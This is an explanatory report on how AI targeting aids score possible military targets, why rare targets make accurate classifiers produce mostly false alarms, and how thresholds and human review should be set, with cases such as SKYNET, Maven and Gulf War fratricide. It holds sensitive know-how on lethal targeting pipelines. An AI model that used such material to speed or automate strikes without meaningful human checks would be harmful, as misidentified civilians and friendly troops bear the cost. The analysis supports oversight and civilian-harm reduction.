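# Decision thresholds and human review in AI-assisted targeting when true targets are rare

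## How an AI targeting aid reaches a recommendation and where a person checks it

An AI targeting aid is software that scores or recommends possible military targets for people to decide on. Armed forces use it to search drone video, satellite images, radar returns and intercepted messages, because their sensors collect far more than their analysts can look at. People have to decide how high a score justifies a recommendation to strike, and to check that recommendation before anyone fires. Both jobs are harder when true targets are rare and nearly everything the sensors pick up is something else, such as a friendly vehicle, a civilian car, a house or a rock.

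Automation in targeting is older than present-day AI. Patriot and Aegis, air defence systems that the US military deployed in the 1980s, could engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switched that mode on (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*). Aids of that generation followed rules that people had written in advance. Newer ones extract statistical patterns from large datasets, which often makes it hard to trace how an input led to an output (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024, *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*).

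Some of this software only sorts intelligence, and some nominates targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) separates the two, arguing that planners who use AI to process intelligence still make the gravest decisions themselves, whereas software that nominates targets lets people hand over the decision about who lives or dies. In practice the distinction can blur. Software that draws boxes around trucks on a screen is processing intelligence, but it is in effect nominating targets if someone starts to use the boxes as a list of things to hit.

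### From sensor to strike

Suppose a drone's thermal camera picks up a warm shape at the edge of a wood. This is detection, and nobody yet knows what the shape is. Classification comes next, as a series of questions that the Office of Technology Assessment's *Who Goes There* (1993), a study of friendly fire for the US Congress, sets out in order. Is the shape a vehicle or a large warm rock? If it is a vehicle, does it have wheels or tracks? If it has tracks, is it a tank or a personnel carrier? If it is a tank, who built it, and does it belong to an ally or to the enemy?

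Image software can identify what an object is without determining whose it is. The Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* lists some of the things that one US Army tool detects in satellite images, including missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. These are types of equipment, and a towed gun looks much the same whoever owns it. An analyst studying photographs of an enemy's interior can assume that every vehicle there is hostile and ask only what type it is. Combat identification, which means telling friend, enemy and neutral apart before firing, requires determining whose vehicle it is. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this a potentially much harder problem. Good test results on vehicle types are therefore weak evidence that a tool can determine allegiance.

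The software usually outputs a number, the score, which rises as the object looks more like the targets in the training data. The threshold is the score above which the software labels an object a target. A score of 0.9 means a nine-in-ten chance only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that nine in ten of the objects scoring 0.9 are targets. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call the confidence estimates of AI classifiers "often dubious", because a classifier can give a wrong label high confidence.

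Outside the military, designers often use two thresholds. In the scheme of *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), the software accepts very high scores, discards very low ones and sends the uncertain ones in between to a person. In US targeting, even very high scores must go to a person, because policy still requires people to select every target, as Defense One (2026) reports. The treatment of low scores differs less, because an object below the threshold gets no box on the screen, and a reviewer who looks only at the boxes will never see it.

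The reviewer may receive much more than a box around a detected object. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes an imagined case in which the software combines intercepted calls, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked target list, with a confidence level, sources and an estimate of civilian damage for each entry. An analyst picks a target and asks for ways to strike it. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks for options that use only aircraft already nearby, and the only available weapon has a larger blast. The analyst, the commander and a military lawyer must weigh the added danger to civilians against the chance of losing the target.

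US doctrine has a standard name for each step of such an attack. The table follows the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018).

| Step | What happens | What people check |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Sensors detect something of possible interest | Whether it is a potential target, not a target, or unknown |
| Fix | Staff focus sensors on it | Its identity and exact location |
| Track | Sensors follow it | That they have not lost it |
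| Target | Staff choose a weapon, estimate damage and seek approval | Whether it meets the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, and is not on a restricted list |
| Engage | A commander's order goes out and a unit attacks | Combat identification, before and during the attack |
| Assess | Staff look at the result | Whether the attack had its effect |

An AI recommendation can enter at the find or the fix step, and "human review" can then mean either of two checks. An analyst may check whether the label fits the picture. Operations staff may check whether, if the label is right, they are permitted to attack the object and should. The doctrine calls this second check validation. It starts from a target that somebody has already identified and located, so a wrong label that survives the fix step will look like an established fact by then. When one aircraft carries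 both the sensor and the weapon, the doctrine allows for finding and fixing at nearly the same moment, with a much shorter approval process.

Software can also shorten the chain from detection to attack. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes public demonstrations of the Pentagon's main targeting platform in which a user selects an object that the AI has detected, compares the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike, and orders the attack, all in one interface. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) holds that such tools must support human decisions and not replace them. A person's click on that screen meets this requirement only if the person could have found out if the AI had mislabeled the object.

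### The four outcomes and the rates

Suppose somebody could later learn the truth about every object the software judged. Each object would then fall into one of four cells.

| | True target | Not a target (friend, civilian, other) |
|---|---|---|
| **Software calls it a target** | Hit | False alarm |
| **Software does not call it a target** | Miss | Correct rejection |

A false alarm here can be an ambulance or a friendly tank that the software has recommended for attack. All the relevant rates are calculated from the number of cases in each cell of the confusion matrix.

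| Measure | Calculation | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (hits + misses) ÷ all objects | The share of true targets among all the objects judged |
| Hit rate | hits ÷ (hits + misses) | The share of true targets that the software calls targets |
| False-alarm rate | false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct rejections) | The share of non-targets that the software calls targets |
| Precision | hits ÷ (hits + false alarms) | Of the objects called targets, the share that really are |
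| Nominal accuracy | usually (hits + correct rejections) ÷ all objects | The single figure people quote for how often the system is right, mostly from a test under set conditions |

The base rate of true targets depends on the place and time, not the software. The Office of Technology Assessment observes that a tank commander in a rear assembly area, surrounded by dozens of lethal tanks, never thinks of firing because he knows they are all friendly. A tank with the same silhouette on a ridge in front of him could be hostile.

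Hit rate and precision are easy to confuse. If a developer reports that a system finds nearly all the tanks in a test, that figure is the hit rate. A reviewer deciding whether to believe a box on the screen needs the precision, which is the share of boxes that mark real targets.

Nominal accuracy is vaguer than either. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm* (Lewis and Ilachinski 2022) mentions Chinese software with a reported accuracy of 92 percent at identifying US military aircraft on runways. That number alone doesn't show whether the errors were missed aircraft or other objects mistaken for aircraft, or how many of the test objects were US aircraft. Accuracy measured in one setting also may not hold in another. A classifier trained on winter or European scenes may do badly at finding tanks in a desert (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco), and one trained on sharp images may fail on blurred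 images from combat.

The four cells also apply to the human check. When a reviewer dismisses a recommendation, a false alarm becomes a correct rejection and a hit becomes a miss.

### Wrong targets and other errors

A false alarm can lead a force to attack its own or allied troops, which is called fratricide or friendly fire. It can also lead the force to attack civilians or civilian objects, such as schools or homes.

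Civilians also die when the software is right. A strike on a real enemy position that also kills the family next door counts as a hit in the table above, so even perfect precision would not prevent those deaths. They are distinct from deaths caused by misidentifying civilians as targets, which Lewis and Ilachinski found in about half of the incidents they analyzed in Afghanistan. The US military had assumed that civilian deaths there came from attacks on valid targets with civilians nearby.

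Misidentification has more than one source. Lewis and Ilachinski call it misperception when people take civilians for a threat because of how the civilians look or behave. They call it misassociation when the information about the enemy is sound but somebody attaches it to the wrong people, for instance when a drone crew mistakes a civilian car for the vehicle it was following. A classifier could correctly label both vehicles as cars without helping to prevent this mistake.

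A target record can be wrong even when every image is labeled correctly. Defense One reports that a preliminary Pentagon investigation into the 2026 strike on a girls' school in Iran found that the building had once belonged to the military base next door, and that a fence had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016. If the target list still treated the school as part of the base, a better image classifier or a higher threshold would not necessarily have caught the error. Outdated copies of a list can cause similar errors. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe planners who pass spreadsheets between commands, so a site already moved to the no-strike list can still be listed as a target in someone's old file.

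Other errors come from navigation and communication. During the 1991 Gulf War, a group of US tanks heard by radio that all of a second unit's vehicles were behind it. The group destroyed two Iraqi tanks crossing its front, and minutes later two more armoured vehicles appeared, going the same way. A gunner noticed on his thermal sight the hot wheels typical of US infantry vehicles and called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to the second unit's scouts, who had reported that they were heading north but were going west. *Better "Blue Force" Tracking*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that a review of a 2003 friendly-fire case involving A-10 attack aircraft also found failures of communication and command.

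Poor coordination caused 45 percent of 58 direct-fire fratricides in the Second World War, Korea and Vietnam, and misidentification caused 26 percent, according to US Army figures reproduced by the Office of Technology Assessment. Better identification could prevent more than that 26 percent, because most fratricides result from a series of errors and preventing any one of them may be enough. In one computer simulation of land combat, either perfect knowledge of where everyone was or perfect identification was enough to eliminate fratricide.

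### Three tasks with different problems

In air defence under attack, an operator may have only seconds to decide whether to fire. Operators usually use IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft answers automatically. An answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, since a friendly crew's equipment may have failed. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that most shooters would hesitate to fire on silence alone. When there is no time to review each object, a person may in effect make the decision earlier, by switching on the automatic mode.

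In ground combat, a shooter who sees a vehicle or a soldier has to work out whose side they are on. Modern weapons can hit targets at ranges where neither the eye nor instruments can tell friend from enemy, and both sides may have the same equipment. Here too the shooter may take only seconds to decide, but the rush is not always necessary. In many of the Gulf War fratricides, the shooter was in no imminent danger and could have taken longer.

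Deliberate strikes on people or buildings allow hours or days for review, at least on paper. The standard US cycle for planning air strikes takes 72 hours. Planners spend much of that time matching weapons, aircraft, crews and refuelling to hundreds of targets, so the cycle's length is a poor guide to how long anyone looks at one building. CSIS reports that US forces, with AI help, struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran. Civilians are all around these targets. They may be inside a building where no sensor detects them, or walk into the area after staff have estimated the likely damage, and the fighters among them may not wear uniforms.

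### A running example

An example with invented numbers, not drawn from any known operation, makes the effect of rare targets easier to follow. In it, an AI targeting aid scans 100,000 objects in one region, of which 100 are true targets. The rest are mostly civilian vehicles and buildings, with some friendly forces.

The search takes place ahead of planned strikes, so nobody is under fire and there is some time for review. The software scores every object and calls it a target if its score is above a threshold, which is the same for all objects. A person then checks each object that the software calls a target, without knowing which of them are among the 100. The person does not see the objects that the software doesn't call targets.

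## Why an accurate system can be mostly wrong when targets are rare

Suppose the software in the running example correctly classifies 93.32 percent of true targets and 93.32 percent of everything else. Of the 100 true targets in the region, it identifies about 93 and misses about 7. It also misclassifies 6.68 percent of the 99,900 other objects, producing about 6,674 false alarms.

The reviewer then has a list of 6,767 recommendations, of which 93 are real targets. Precision is 93 ÷ 6,767, or 1.4 percent, even though the software classified 93.3 percent of the 100,000 objects correctly. False alarms outnumber hits because there are 999 non-targets for every target, and 6.68 percent of 99,900 non-targets is far more than 93.3 percent of 100 targets.

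Most people do not expect an accurate test to produce mostly false alarms when the condition it looks for is rare. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the standard medical example. In its example, mammograms detect 80 percent of breast cancers and correctly clear 90 percent of women without cancer, and 1 percent of the women screened have cancer. Among 1,000 women, that produces 8 true positives and 99 false ones, so only about 7 percent of those who test positive have cancer. Some physicians put that figure at 80 percent, which is the hit rate, or the share of cancers the test detects.

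### The formula

Write b for the base rate, h for the hit rate and f for the false-alarm rate. Among N objects there are bN targets, and the software calls hbN of them targets. There are (1 − b)N non-targets, and it calls f(1 − b)N of those targets too. Dividing the hits by all the recommendations gives the precision, and N cancels:

precision = bh ÷ [bh + (1 − b)f]

This is Bayes' rule, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, applied to a single recommendation. For the running example, it gives (0.001 × 0.9332) ÷ (0.001 × 0.9332 + 0.999 × 0.0668) = 0.0138.

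The rule is easier to use without a calculator when it is written in odds. The odds that a recommended object is a target are b/(1 − b) multiplied by h/f. The software is 14 times as likely to recommend a given target as a given non-target, so h/f is 14. Before the software runs, the odds that a given object is a target are 1 to 999. If the software recommends the object, the odds rise to 14 to 999, or about 1 to 71. That helps someone decide where to point a better camera, but the recommendations would make a very poor strike list because nearly all of them are non-targets.

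When targets are rare, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than reducing misses. A perfect hit rate would raise precision only from 1.4 to 1.5 percent. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would raise it to 48 percent, and the rate would have to fall to about 1 in 9,600 for nine recommendations in ten to be right. In *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf*, Cazares (2017) tells managers of US defence and homeland-security programmes that when threats are extremely rare, high precision requires a false-alarm rate of approximately zero.

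Raising the threshold lowers the false-alarm rate but can also make the system miss true targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) models a surveillance system that flags anyone who matches enough suspicious attributes. Requiring more matches reduces false alarms very quickly. But once the requirement exceeds the number of matches a true target usually shows, the system also misses targets, and precision may level off or improve more slowly. The best threshold therefore depends on how much harm false alarms and missed targets each cause.

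### What "90 percent accurate" can mean

A claim of 90 percent accuracy could refer to at least six quantities, with very different consequences for the running example.

| What the 90 percent is | What follows for the 100,000 objects |
|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90 hits and 10 misses; any number of false alarms |
| Share of non-targets classified correctly | 9,990 false alarms; any number of misses |
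| Share of all objects in the region classified correctly | At least 9,900 false alarms; precision of 1 percent at most |
| Share classified correctly in a test with equal numbers of targets and non-targets | Anything from 0 to 19,980 false alarms |
| Precision | One recommendation in ten is wrong; any number of misses |
| The software's average confidence in its own labels | Nothing, until someone compares the labels with the truth |

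Press reports on Lavender, an Israeli system that scored people as suspected militants, quote a figure of 90 percent, and readers need to know which of the six measures it refers to. The share of all objects classified correctly is the least useful of the six when targets are rare. In the running example, software that never called anything a target would still classify 99.9 percent of objects correctly.

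Cazares traces some disputes over military detectors to this confusion. A detector can score well on the hit rate and false-alarm rate its developers test, yet have such low precision that operators start ignoring its alarms. In 1987 an Iraqi jet attacked a US warship off Bahrain and killed 37 sailors. Someone had switched off the audible alarm on the ship's radar-warning system because its frequent beeps bothered him, and the operator was looking away when the visual warning flashed.

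### Why precision changes from place to place

Precision depends on the base rate as well as the software, so it varies with where the software is used. The five settings below use the same software, with the same hit rate and false-alarm rate.

| Base rate | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 61% |
| 1 in 100 | 12% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.14% |

A developer who tests on equal numbers of tanks and civilian trucks can truthfully report a precision of 93 percent, but a unit that uses the software in the region from the running example will get 1.4 percent. The same drop can happen within one campaign when the fighting moves from an armoured front into a city. The imbalance can be even greater in air defence. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, nearly every aircraft that US Patriot crews could see was friendly.

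Cazares recommends a simple remedy. Testers measure the hit rate and false-alarm rate on an even mix of targets and non-targets, which gives them plenty of targets to work with, and then use a realistic base rate to calculate the precision to expect in the field. Nobody knows the true base rate in advance, but old records or intelligence tips may give a rough estimate. The calculated precision can still be far off, because at the bottom of the table, a base rate that is wrong by a factor of ten makes the precision wrong by about as much.

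The remedy also assumes that the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, and they may not. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* recounts a test that Major General Daniel Simpson described in 2021. According to HotHardware's *US Air Force Finds AI Brittle And Not Great At Tactical Targeting*, the experimental software had learned to find a single missile seen at an oblique angle, and the Air Force then had it look for several missiles seen from almost straight above. The software's confidence implied a success rate of 90 percent, but the real rate was closer to 25 percent. An operator could not have seen the problem from the confidence figures. Recalculating precision for a new base rate would not fix it, because the hit rate and false-alarm rate in the formula are wrong too.

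### Per object, per flight or per day

A false-alarm rate is the share of non-targets that set off an alarm, so calculating it requires a count of non-targets. The running example has a list of 100,000 objects, but many real detectors have no such list. Cazares describes a device that travels ahead of a convoy and raises an alarm wherever it detects a buried bomb. Testers can count its false alarms but not its correct rejections, because a road has no definite number of places without a bomb. They could divide the road into sections, but the rate would then depend on the length they chose. One-centimetre sections would give about a thousand times as many correct rejections as ten-metre sections, and so a far lower false-alarm rate. Developers of such devices therefore often report false alarms per hour, per area or per distance.

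Images raise the same difficulty. Suppose the search in the running example takes ten days, with five drone flights a day, and the software cuts the footage into a million small tiles. Its 6,674 false alarms then equal 6.7 percent of the non-target objects or 0.67 percent of the tiles, and average 133 per flight or 667 per day. The rate per tile looks ten times better than the rate per object, though both count the same false alarms. The daily figure is the useful one for planning human review. At ten minutes a check, 667 false alarms would take 111 hours of work every day.

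If the software judged every object afresh on each of the ten days, and its errors were independent from day to day, it would mistake half of the non-targets for targets at least once (1 − 0.9332¹⁰ = 0.50). Real errors are rarely so independent, because a van that looks like a missile launcher on Monday will probably look like one on Tuesday. The share of non-targets mistaken for targets at least once would then lie between 6.7 and 50 percent, and a test on single images could not determine where.

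A false-alarm rate that sounds negligible for one person can make a false alarm likely across a large population. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* considers the chance that a system flags at least one innocent person. With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, 99,900 non-targets, and independent errors, that chance is 63 percent.

The base rate also depends on which group of vehicles is counted. A white van may be one of the vehicles in the region, one of those on a particular road, and one of the few that stopped at a suspected arms depot last night. Perhaps 1 in 1,000 of the region's vehicles are targets, and 1 in 20 of those that stopped at the depot. Bayes' rule therefore gives a different probability that the van is a target depending on which group is used. Statisticians and philosophers call this the reference-class problem.

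The right class for judging a list of recommendations is the set of objects that the software scored, since only those can become false alarms. If planners feed the software only vehicles that stopped at the depot, they can use the higher base rate. If the software scanned the whole region and the depot visit already raised the van's score, applying the higher base rate to that score counts the visit twice. Planners who narrow the class also need new error rates. Innocent vehicles that visit an arms depot probably look more like targets than innocent vehicles in general, so the false-alarm rate among them is likely higher.

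### Screening in stages

Narrowing the class of objects a detector examines is still the main practical answer to rare targets, and a first detector can narrow that class for a second. Cazares, of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a US research institute, shows this with an imaginary airport that screens 10,100 pieces of air cargo, 100 of which contain explosives.

| | First system | Second system |
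|---|---|---|
| Items examined | 10,100 | 590 |
| Threats among them | 100 (1%) | 90 (15%) |
| Hit rate | 90% | 98% |
| False-alarm rate | 5% | 4% |
| Hits | 90 | 88 |
| False alarms | 500 | 20 |
| Precision | 15% | 81% |

Most of the improvement comes from the base rate, which the first system has raised from 1 to 15 percent. The second system is also slightly better than the first, but that contributes little. If it examined all 10,100 items by itself, it would find 98 threats and raise 400 false alarms, for a precision of only 20 percent. A second system no better than the first would still reach 76 percent on the 590 items the first one passed along.

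The drawback is that the two systems together miss 12 of 100 bombs. The first misses ten, which never reach the second, and the second misses two more. Cazares leaves it to programme managers to decide whether that is acceptable.

In the running example, a second stage with the same error rates would reduce the 6,767 recommendations to 533, of which 87 would be real targets, a precision of 16 percent. A third such stage would leave about 111 recommendations, including 81 of the original 100 targets, for a precision of 73 percent.

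These calculations assume that the later stage makes its errors independently of the earlier one. But the false alarms it receives are the objects the first stage misclassified, and a system that uses the same sensor and the same features may well misclassify them again. In the extreme case, running identical software twice on identical images would return the same 6,767 objects, and precision would stay at 1.4 percent. A second stage helps most when it uses new information, such as data from a different sensor, a view from another angle or a report from someone on the ground. The same applies to human reviewers, who often look at the same picture as the software.

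### SKYNET

The most detailed public figures for a search of this kind come from SKYNET, a US National Security Agency (NSA) programme that scored phone users in Pakistan as possible couriers for al-Qaeda's leaders. The figures appear in the NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of slides from June 2012 that Edward Snowden leaked and The Intercept (2015) published.

The analysts started with seven phones belonging to known couriers. They used call records to calculate 80 features of each phone's use and movements, such as how often it travelled. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the predictions of many decision trees, to tell six of the couriers from other phone users. They tested whether it could find the seventh, and repeated this with each courier held out in turn. For comparison, they used 100,000 randomly chosen phones and assumed that none belonged to a target.

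With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, the false-alarm rate was 0.18 percent. After the analysts added training examples from intelligence reports that contained the word "courier", the rate fell to 0.008 percent, or 8 phones in 100,000.

The NSA ran its classifiers on about 55 million phones. A false alarm rate of 0.18 percent would produce 99,000 false alarms, according to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, and a rate of 0.008 percent would produce 4,400. Precision also depends on how many of the phones belonged to couriers, which nobody outside the agency can say, and perhaps nobody inside it either. If, for illustration, there were 1,000 courier phones, the classifier would catch half of them, or 500. Precision would then be 0.5 percent at the higher false alarm rate and 10 percent at the lower one. Even at the lower rate, the data would have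 to include 8,800 courier phones for half the flagged phones to belong to couriers.

The false-alarm rates may be inaccurate. If the random phones included a few real couriers, the test counted them as errors and slightly overstated the rate. The choice of comparison group can matter much more. In early experiments, a simpler classifier had an equal error rate (the value at which the miss rate and the false-alarm rate are equal) of 10 to 20 percent. It did much worse when the analysts restricted the non-targets to phones that had been in Pakistan and never outside Pakistan and Afghanistan. Patrick Ball, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told SC Magazine that the random forest is a good algorithm but that SKYNET's training data were insufficient and unrepresentative and its validation inadequate.

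The analysts also found that, of the 500 highest-scoring phones among the 55 million, 21 were already "tasked", or under NSA surveillance. A random selection of 500 would have included 0.64 on average. This is good evidence that the scores carried information, but weaker evidence about precision, because whether a phone was tasked doesn't establish whether it belonged to a courier.

According to the slides, the highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore probably belonged to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who had interviewed Osama bin Laden. The slides label him a member of al-Qaeda, which he "absolutely" denied to The Intercept. He already had a watch-list number, so the label did not come from SKYNET alone. If he was simply a reporter, his high score is easy to explain, because someone whose job is to meet militants will travel and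 use a phone in some of the ways a courier does. False alarms are more common among some groups than others, so testing the software on random phones is a poor way to measure how often it flags people like him.

Very little is known about what the NSA did with the scores. The agency declined to tell The Intercept how it uses information about the people SKYNET identifies. A second set of slides that The Intercept published lists the courier models as one analytic among several, alongside simpler checks such as frequent handset swapping, and mentions a "human in the loop" who evaluates and prioritises travel reports. Jim Treinen, a security executive who spoke to SC Magazine, thought the algorithm more likely advised analysts than made decisions. The slides do not establish that the agency ever acted on everyone above the tested threshold, or that any score led to a strike. The 99,000 false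 alarms are therefore the number that threshold would produce if the NSA applied it to all 55 million phones, not a count of people anyone targeted.

### How many tests a low rate needs

Network security has the same problem as targeting, because attacks are a tiny share of the traffic that detection software examines. Stefan Axelsson warned in 2000 that such software needs a very low false-alarm rate. Erbacher (2022) found in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* that the field still had no clear understanding of how low that rate must be. He argues that false alarms deserve as much analysis as the attacks the software detects.

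Even a developer who knows the rate required may be unable to demonstrate it. Suppose the software judges n non-targets in a test and raises no false alarm. The true rate could still be above zero. If it is f, and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean test is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of f at which this chance has fallen to 5 percent:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − f) = ln 0.05, which is close to −3. For small f, ln(1 − f) is nearly −f, so f is about 3/n.

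A test on 1,000 non-targets with no false alarms therefore supports only the claim that the false-alarm rate is below 0.3 percent. In the running example, that could still mean about 300 false alarms alongside 93 hits. Reducing the expected number of false alarms to one would require a rate of 1 in 100,000. Supporting that rate would take a test on about 300,000 non-targets, three times the number of objects in the region, with no false alarms. If one false alarm occurred during the test, the number needed would rise to about 474,000.

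The trials also have to be independent, which is hard to arrange with video. A drone camera filming one parked truck at 30 frames a second collects 300,000 frames in under three hours. Even if the software labels every frame correctly, the test covers only one truck in one place in one afternoon's light.

True targets are scarcer than non-targets, so the hit rate is usually even less certain. By the same reasoning, software that finds all seven known targets could have a true hit rate as low as 65 percent. To support a hit rate of at least 95 percent, the software would have to find 59 known targets without a miss.

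SKYNET's analysts had phones from seven couriers and set the threshold to catch half of them. Catching three of seven is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from 10 to 82 percent, and catching four of seven with 18 to 90 percent. The small sample also makes the false-alarm rate uncertain, because the analysts set the threshold using the scores of those same seven phones, and one unusual courier could have moved the threshold considerably. Even with the threshold taken as given, 8 false alarms in 100,000 phones is compatible with anywhere from about 1,900 to 8,700 in 55 million.

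The slides' other measure of success, mean reciprocal rank, got worse when the analysts added the training examples that had cut the false-alarm rate more than twentyfold. Mean reciprocal rank is the average of one divided by each held-out courier's place in the ranking, so higher is better, and it fell from 1/9.9 to 1/14. With only seven couriers, it is hard to tell how much of either change was chance. The NSA had also already identified all seven, so the test could not measure how well the software would find couriers who had escaped notice by behaving differently.

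## Where the threshold should be set

Signal detection theory describes the trade-off between false alarms and misses and gives a rule for choosing the threshold. McClelland (2011), in *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*, traces the theory to the military problem of detecting aircraft by radar. Radiologists and psychologists later adopted it.

### Two overlapping distributions

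Suppose an analyst who knows which objects are targets plots the software's scores in two histograms, one for targets and one for everything else. Targets usually score higher, but the histograms overlap because some trucks look enough like missile launchers to score higher than some real launchers.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates this with glaucoma, an eye disease that usually comes with high pressure in the eye. In its example, pressure runs from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. Wherever a doctor sets the threshold between 10 and 40, some healthy eyes will be above it and some diseased eyes below it.

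The simplest version of the theory assumes that both histograms are normal (bell-shaped) curves of equal width. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d prime", is the distance between their means in standard deviations. If the non-target scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the target scores have a mean of d′. For a threshold t,

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t)

hit rate = 1 − Φ(t − d′)

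where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations above its mean. In the running example d′ is 3, and the threshold so far has been 1.5, halfway between the two means. The formulas then give a false-alarm rate of 6.68 percent and a hit rate of 93.32 percent, as in the earlier calculations.

Lowering the threshold from very high to very low raises both the hit rate and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 100 percent. Plotting the first against the second gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Random guessing gives a straight diagonal line, and the better the software, the further its curve rises above that line. The area under the curve is the chance that a randomly chosen target scores higher than a randomly chosen non-target. It is 50 percent for guessing and 98.3 percent for the software in the running example, where d′ is 3. By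 that measure the software is very good. General radiologists judging whether abnormalities on mammograms were cancer reached 81 percent in a study that Swets and colleagues describe.

### A better detector and a more cautious one

One system may have fewer false alarms than another because it separates targets from non-targets better, or only because its threshold is higher. Testers can distinguish the two explanations if they know both rates. Under the equal-width model,

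d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z is the inverse of Φ and converts a share back into standard deviations.

Swets and colleagues describe two possible thresholds for reading mammograms. The stricter one detects 80 percent of cancers with a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, and the more lenient one detects 95 percent with a false-alarm rate of 50 percent. The formula gives nearly the same d′ for both, 1.68 and 1.64, so the lenient threshold finds more cancers only because it flags more women.

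A real improvement raises the whole curve, so the hit rate is higher at any given false-alarm rate. The general radiologists in that study later read the same mammograms with a checklist of features and a computed probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, their hit rate rose from 67 to 80 percent.

Military observers also differ in caution. In *A Model of False Alarms in Target Acquisition by Human Observers*, Silk (1995) analysed US Army tests in which people searched simulated infrared images for vehicles and rated their confidence in each find. Observers differed much more in their thresholds than in their sensitivity. Some had the same mix of hits and false alarms when fully confident as others had when marking anything of possible interest.

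Orders can move the threshold too. Turner (1995), in *Quantifying Human Performance of a Dynamic Military Target Detection Task*, imagines one pilot with unlimited weapons and orders to fire at anything that remotely resembles a target, and another with few weapons and orders to fire only when certain. The first pilot will have more hits and more false alarms, even if both have equally good eyes and sensors.

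McClelland recommends judging a detector by d′ or by the area under the curve, because the percentage of correct answers depends on the threshold and the base rate as well as on the detector's quality.

### The rule that minimises expected cost

A system's threshold should depend on more than its sensitivity. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) treats the overlap of the distributions, the base rate and the payoffs as separate inputs to one decision. The threshold that maximises the expected payoff depends on all three.

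Take one object, and let P be the probability that it is a target, given its score. Let C_FA be the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Calling the object a target has an expected cost of (1 − P) × C_FA, because it does harm only if the object is not a target. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of P × C_M. Calling it a target is the cheaper choice when

(1 − P) × C_FA < P × C_M

which rearranges to

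P > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_M)

If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, the software should call an object a target only when the probability is above 10/11, or 91 percent. It should not flag an object that is 80 percent likely to be a target. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a civilian example of the same logic, in which a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

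Converting this into a threshold on the score takes one more step. The likelihood ratio L is how many times more common a given score is among targets than among non-targets. By Bayes' rule, the odds P/(1 − P) equal L multiplied by the base-rate odds b/(1 − b). The condition on P is the same as requiring odds above C_FA/C_M, so the software should call an object a target when

L > [(1 − b) ÷ b] × [C_FA ÷ C_M]

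Swets and colleagues credit this result to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox in 1954. Their version also counts the benefits of correct decisions. The shorter form above gives the same answer if each cost measures how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same object. It is easy to make mistakes when defining these costs. Elkan found a public loan dataset that assigned the bank a cost for refusing a good customer but none for refusing a bad one, although the bank's cash position is the same after either refusal.

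For two normal curves of equal width, L = exp(d′x − d′²/2) at score x. Writing K for the right-hand side of the rule, taking logarithms and solving for x gives the best threshold:

t = d′/2 + ln(K)/d′

The first term is the midpoint between the two means. The second is how far above the midpoint the threshold should be, which *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* calls the optimal criterion. This distance is zero only when K is 1, for instance when targets and non-targets are equally common and the two errors are equally serious.

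### The best threshold in the running example

If one object in a thousand is a target and a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss, K is 999 × 10 = 9,990. The natural logarithm of K is 9.21, so the best threshold is 1.5 + 9.21/3 = 4.57 standard deviations above the non-target mean. The table shows the expected results for the 100,000 objects at different thresholds, counting each miss as 1 unit of harm and each false alarm as 10.

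| Threshold | Hits | False alarms | Precision | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 93 | 6,674 | 1.4% | 66,747 |
| 3 | 50 | 135 | 27% | 1,399 |
| 4 | 16 | 3.2 | 83% | 116 |
| 4.57 | 5.8 | 0.24 | 96% | 96.6 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 0.03 | 99% | 98.0 |
| No recommendations at all | 0 | 0 | – | 100 |

At its best threshold, software that was 93 percent accurate in a balanced test recommends about six objects and misses 94 of the 100 targets. It misses so many because only the few targets with extreme scores stand out enough from the non-targets. An ordinary target scores about 3, a score that is 90 times as likely for a target as for a non-target. But there are 999 non-targets for every target, so an object with this score has odds of only 90 to 999 of being a target, a probability of about 8 percent. Striking every such object would mean hitting about 11 non-targets for each target.

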